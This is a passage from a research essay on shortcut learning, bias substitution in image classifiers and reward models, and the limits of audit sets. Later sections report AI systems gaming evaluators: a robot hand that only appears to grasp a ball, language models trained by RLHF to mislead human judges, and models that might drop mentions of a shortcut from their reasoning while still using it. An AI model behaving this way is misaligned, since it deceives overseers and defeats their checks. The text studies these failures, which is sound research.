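The same thing can happen with human feedback, even if reviewers always prefer the correct answer. Suppose a model uses a confident tone in 70 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. In 49 per cent of comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one, only the correct answer sounds confident (0.7 × 0.7), and in 9 per cent, only the wrong answer does (0.3 × 0.3). So when the tones differ, reviewers prefer the confident answer about 84 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to favour confidence, and a penalty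 on some other cue, such as length, will not prevent this.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for measuring substitution. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the vehicle 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25 per cent of the pictures.

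The table shows accuracy on pictures with the training proportions, then how many percentage points it changed when one or both shortcuts misled.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
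| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, first model stopped after 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model stopped after 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO was given labels for only one shortcut, the loss of accuracy from the other more than doubled. Labels for both reduced the losses from each shortcut and from the two combined, but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points.

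The shortcut that JTT suppresses depends on when its first model stops training. After one epoch (one pass through the data), an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation pictures and the object in 60.6 per cent, so its mistakes were mainly on pictures with unusual backgrounds. After two epochs, its answers matched the background and the object about equally often. When the first model stopped there, JTT reduced the loss from the object but increased the loss from the background.

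Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a new background, and another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. The method did well on all three tests, but designers have to list the shortcuts and supply a way to alter each one.

### Lost cancellation

A larger loss of accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a linear model whose cues are independent of each other for a given label. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a cue that is right with probability ρ a vote of size

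ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)],

and the sum of the votes decides the label. Randomising a cue in training reduces its vote to zero and leaves the other votes unchanged.

Suppose the vehicle's shape is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a vote of 2.20. The background and the object are each right 95 per cent of the time, which gives each a vote of 2.94. The table shows the total vote for the correct label when the shape is right. A negative total means a wrong answer.

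| Randomised in training | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.09 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.69 |
| Object | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Object and background | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Randomising the object makes the model fail on pictures with a misleading background, because the object's vote no longer cancels out the background's, which is still 2.94. The worst case nevertheless improves from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proved that in this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can lower that of other groups. The Group DRO results on UrbanCars fit this pattern. Labels for one shortcut made the other more harmful on its own, but accuracy improved where both misled.

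Lost cancellation also seems to explain much of the effect in deep networks. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95 per cent of the time. Randomising a helpful shortcut while another was misleading lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Alavi predicted the size of such changes by subtracting the randomised shortcut's measured effect from the network's score on each picture, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes.

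Lost cancellation is not strictly substitution, because the network may not rely on the second shortcut more than it did before. The difference matters more for diagnosis than for users, who see new mistakes either way.

### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Across a wide range of models, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points overall but rose by 26.7 points on cartons.

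Larger training sets did not remove the problem. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark, even without training on ImageNet. One of its web datasets also contained watermarked pictures of cartons.

The evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where the changes were much larger. Retraining the last layer on repainted images made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on the carton class rose from 30 to 36 points. It rose by the same amount after training with altered backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. The overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9 with repainted images and 25.0 with altered backgrounds.

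### Searching for the next shortcut

If fixing one shortcut exposes another, designers can keep looking until they find no more. Alavi turns this into a procedure called PEEL:

1. Propose edits that should not change the label, such as replacing the background.
2. Measure how much each edit changes the model's score, compared with edits known to be harmless.
3. Check a sample of the edited pictures, and discard any kind of edit that often changes the object itself.
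4. Retrain on edited pictures, and repeat until no edit has more effect than the harmless ones.

With exact editing tools, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for Group DRO. A version that had to propose and generate its own edits reached 72.0 per cent. On CelebA, that version scored 42.8 per cent, slightly below the 44.8 per cent for ordinary training. The main weakness was the image editor. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

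Step 2 measures scores because several shortcuts can mask each other's effects. In a test with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's answer because the others outweighed it. A search that counted only changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score-based search found all eight. Adebayo and colleagues' test also counts changed answers, so it could miss overlapping shortcuts too.

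Bad edits are a bigger danger when some shortcuts remain. An edit that swaps the bird but keeps the old label teaches the model that the bird is unreliable. In the linear model, the share of bad edits must stay below

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is the reliability of the intended cue, R is the sum of the remaining shortcuts' votes and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). If p is 0.98 and one shortcut with 95 per cent reliability remains, the limit is about 3 per cent. With no shortcuts left, it is 50 per cent. In a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, Alavi randomised only the background and then made 5 per cent of the edits bad. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent.

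Researchers still know little about how shortcuts interact in language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists ten kinds of shortcut that these models take when they learn from a prompt, and leaves their combined effect to future research. The 2025 paper on *MiMu*, a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, also treats their interactions as an open question.

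### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers try to correct for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when they do. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers compared three values of λ, with four 600-step training runs for each. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open questions, for which the model had to write an answer and state its confidence. The last row of the table gives the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

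| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-question accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Confidence higher when correct | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain these changes. The model did not become significantly more or less likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected.

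Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. They argue that reward models tend to score confident answers highly and that a length penalty discourages hedging. This is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the trained model relied more on confidence to earn reward. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from a fall in accuracy. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, so the size of the effect may differ with others.

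### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues classify such outcomes by comparing the model trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original reward. They check whether true reward, meaning what the developers want, has changed, and whether any unwanted feature other than the corrected one has changed on average.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
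|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further category for corrections whose outcome depends on which data the developers used to estimate the bias.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from an audit set can always distinguish a successful correction from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the set.

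A simple example is enough for the proof. Each answer is described by three numbers, its length, confidence and quality, and the true reward is its quality. The reward model adds the three numbers, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three numbers are uncorrelated.

1. Training raises the score but also penalises departures from the starting model, with strength β. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, training on a score with weights c moves the average answer to Σc/β.
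2. Let each number have variance 1 in the starting model's answers. Length has correlation a with confidence and b with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.
3. With the original score, c = (1, 1, 1), so average confidence becomes (1 + a)/β and average quality (1 + b)/β.
4. With the corrected score, c = (0, 1, 1), so both averages become 1/β.
5. The correction therefore changes confidence by −a/β and quality by −b/β.

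The next table shows four starting models, with β set to 1.

| a | b | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so the audit scores are too. Only a and b differ, and they describe answers outside the audit set. A change in confidence counts in either direction. If longer answers contain more hedging, a is negative and the correction makes the model more confident.

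Audit scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the performance of models optimised against them. The proof also depends on the audit set differing from the starting model's own answers. If they match and β is known, developers can reweight the audit answers to estimate the effect of training, although the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

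The problem also appears in practice. The researchers applied a published length correction to five reward models. On one benchmark, with answers to all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a language model learns by comparing answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than before.

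### Thirty methods and a proposed test

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the researchers' own re-evaluation. Twelve found that the trained model's answers improved, but did not report enough about other biases to rule out that one had replaced the corrected bias. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward after training. Some of the 30 methods may have succeeded without side effects, but none of the works reported enough to show it.

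The proposed remedy is to test a model's answers after optimisation. Developers would use the corrected reward model in a short training run, or to pick the best of several answers, and compare the results with those from the original reward model. They would measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They would repeat the test with at least two starting models, because the four cases in the proof differ only in the starting model.

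A second theorem shows that this information is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in true reward and in the listed features. The information is hard to obtain, though, because developers need a trustworthy measure of true reward. The test can also rule out substitution only among the features they thought to measure.

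### The judge's blind spots

True reward is hardest to measure when reviewers cannot tell good answers from bad ones. If they approve whatever looks right to them, their blind spots become cues that a model can learn, because apparent correctness predicts reward better than actual correctness.

Christiano and colleagues encountered a simple case in their 2017 work on learning from human comparisons. They tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand learned to look, from the camera's position, as if it were grasping the ball without holding it. People rewarded this because they could not judge depth well from the video.

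In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

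| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before (%) | Evaluators' errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards.

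Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the results. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The study's programming reward was also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, because it gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

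A model's written reasoning can help a judge detect a shortcut, but only if the reasoning mentions it. If training penalises such mentions, the model may stop mentioning the shortcut but still use it, so fewer mentions would not show that the model had improved.

### Are narrow fixes to blame?

One reply is that new shortcuts appear because the fixes are too narrow, not because of a flaw in data design or human feedback themselves. The image experiments largely support this for data design. On UrbanCars, methods that dealt with both shortcuts reduced the accuracy lost to each. In Alavi's version of Waterbirds, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark, randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where the watermark was misleading. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 98.2 per cent.

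Designers may not have to deal with every shortcut. In the linear model, all groups are classified correctly when the intended cue's vote is larger than the remaining shortcuts' votes combined. If the vehicle's shape were right 98 per cent of the time, its vote would be 3.89, which is more than the vote of either the background or the object alone, so randomising one of them would be enough. This may be why suppressing one shortcut did little harm in the Waterbirds test, which used a pretrained network that already recognised birds well. The cat-and-dog networks, which were trained from scratch and were much worse at telling the animals apart, lost far more accuracy.

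But a broad fix still covers only the shortcuts that designers include. When Alavi added eight shortcuts to the cat-and-dog pictures and randomised four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Correcting a reward model for several biases at once has the same limit, and designers still cannot tell from a fixed audit set whether the correction worked.

Human feedback is broader in one respect, because a reviewer can reject a bad answer without knowing which shortcut caused it. The length penalty was a formula, but reviewers checking the shorter answers against the facts could have rejected the incorrect ones. So the reply is right that this failure does not count against feedback in general.

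Collecting more human feedback is less likely to help when reviewers cannot recognise the bad answers. In the question-answering task that Wen and colleagues used, evaluators chose between two options and were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before reinforcement learning, while guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. More judgements of the same kind would average out random mistakes but not mistakes that reviewers share. Giving reviewers better information can help. In the grasping task, researchers added visual markers that made depth easier to judge.
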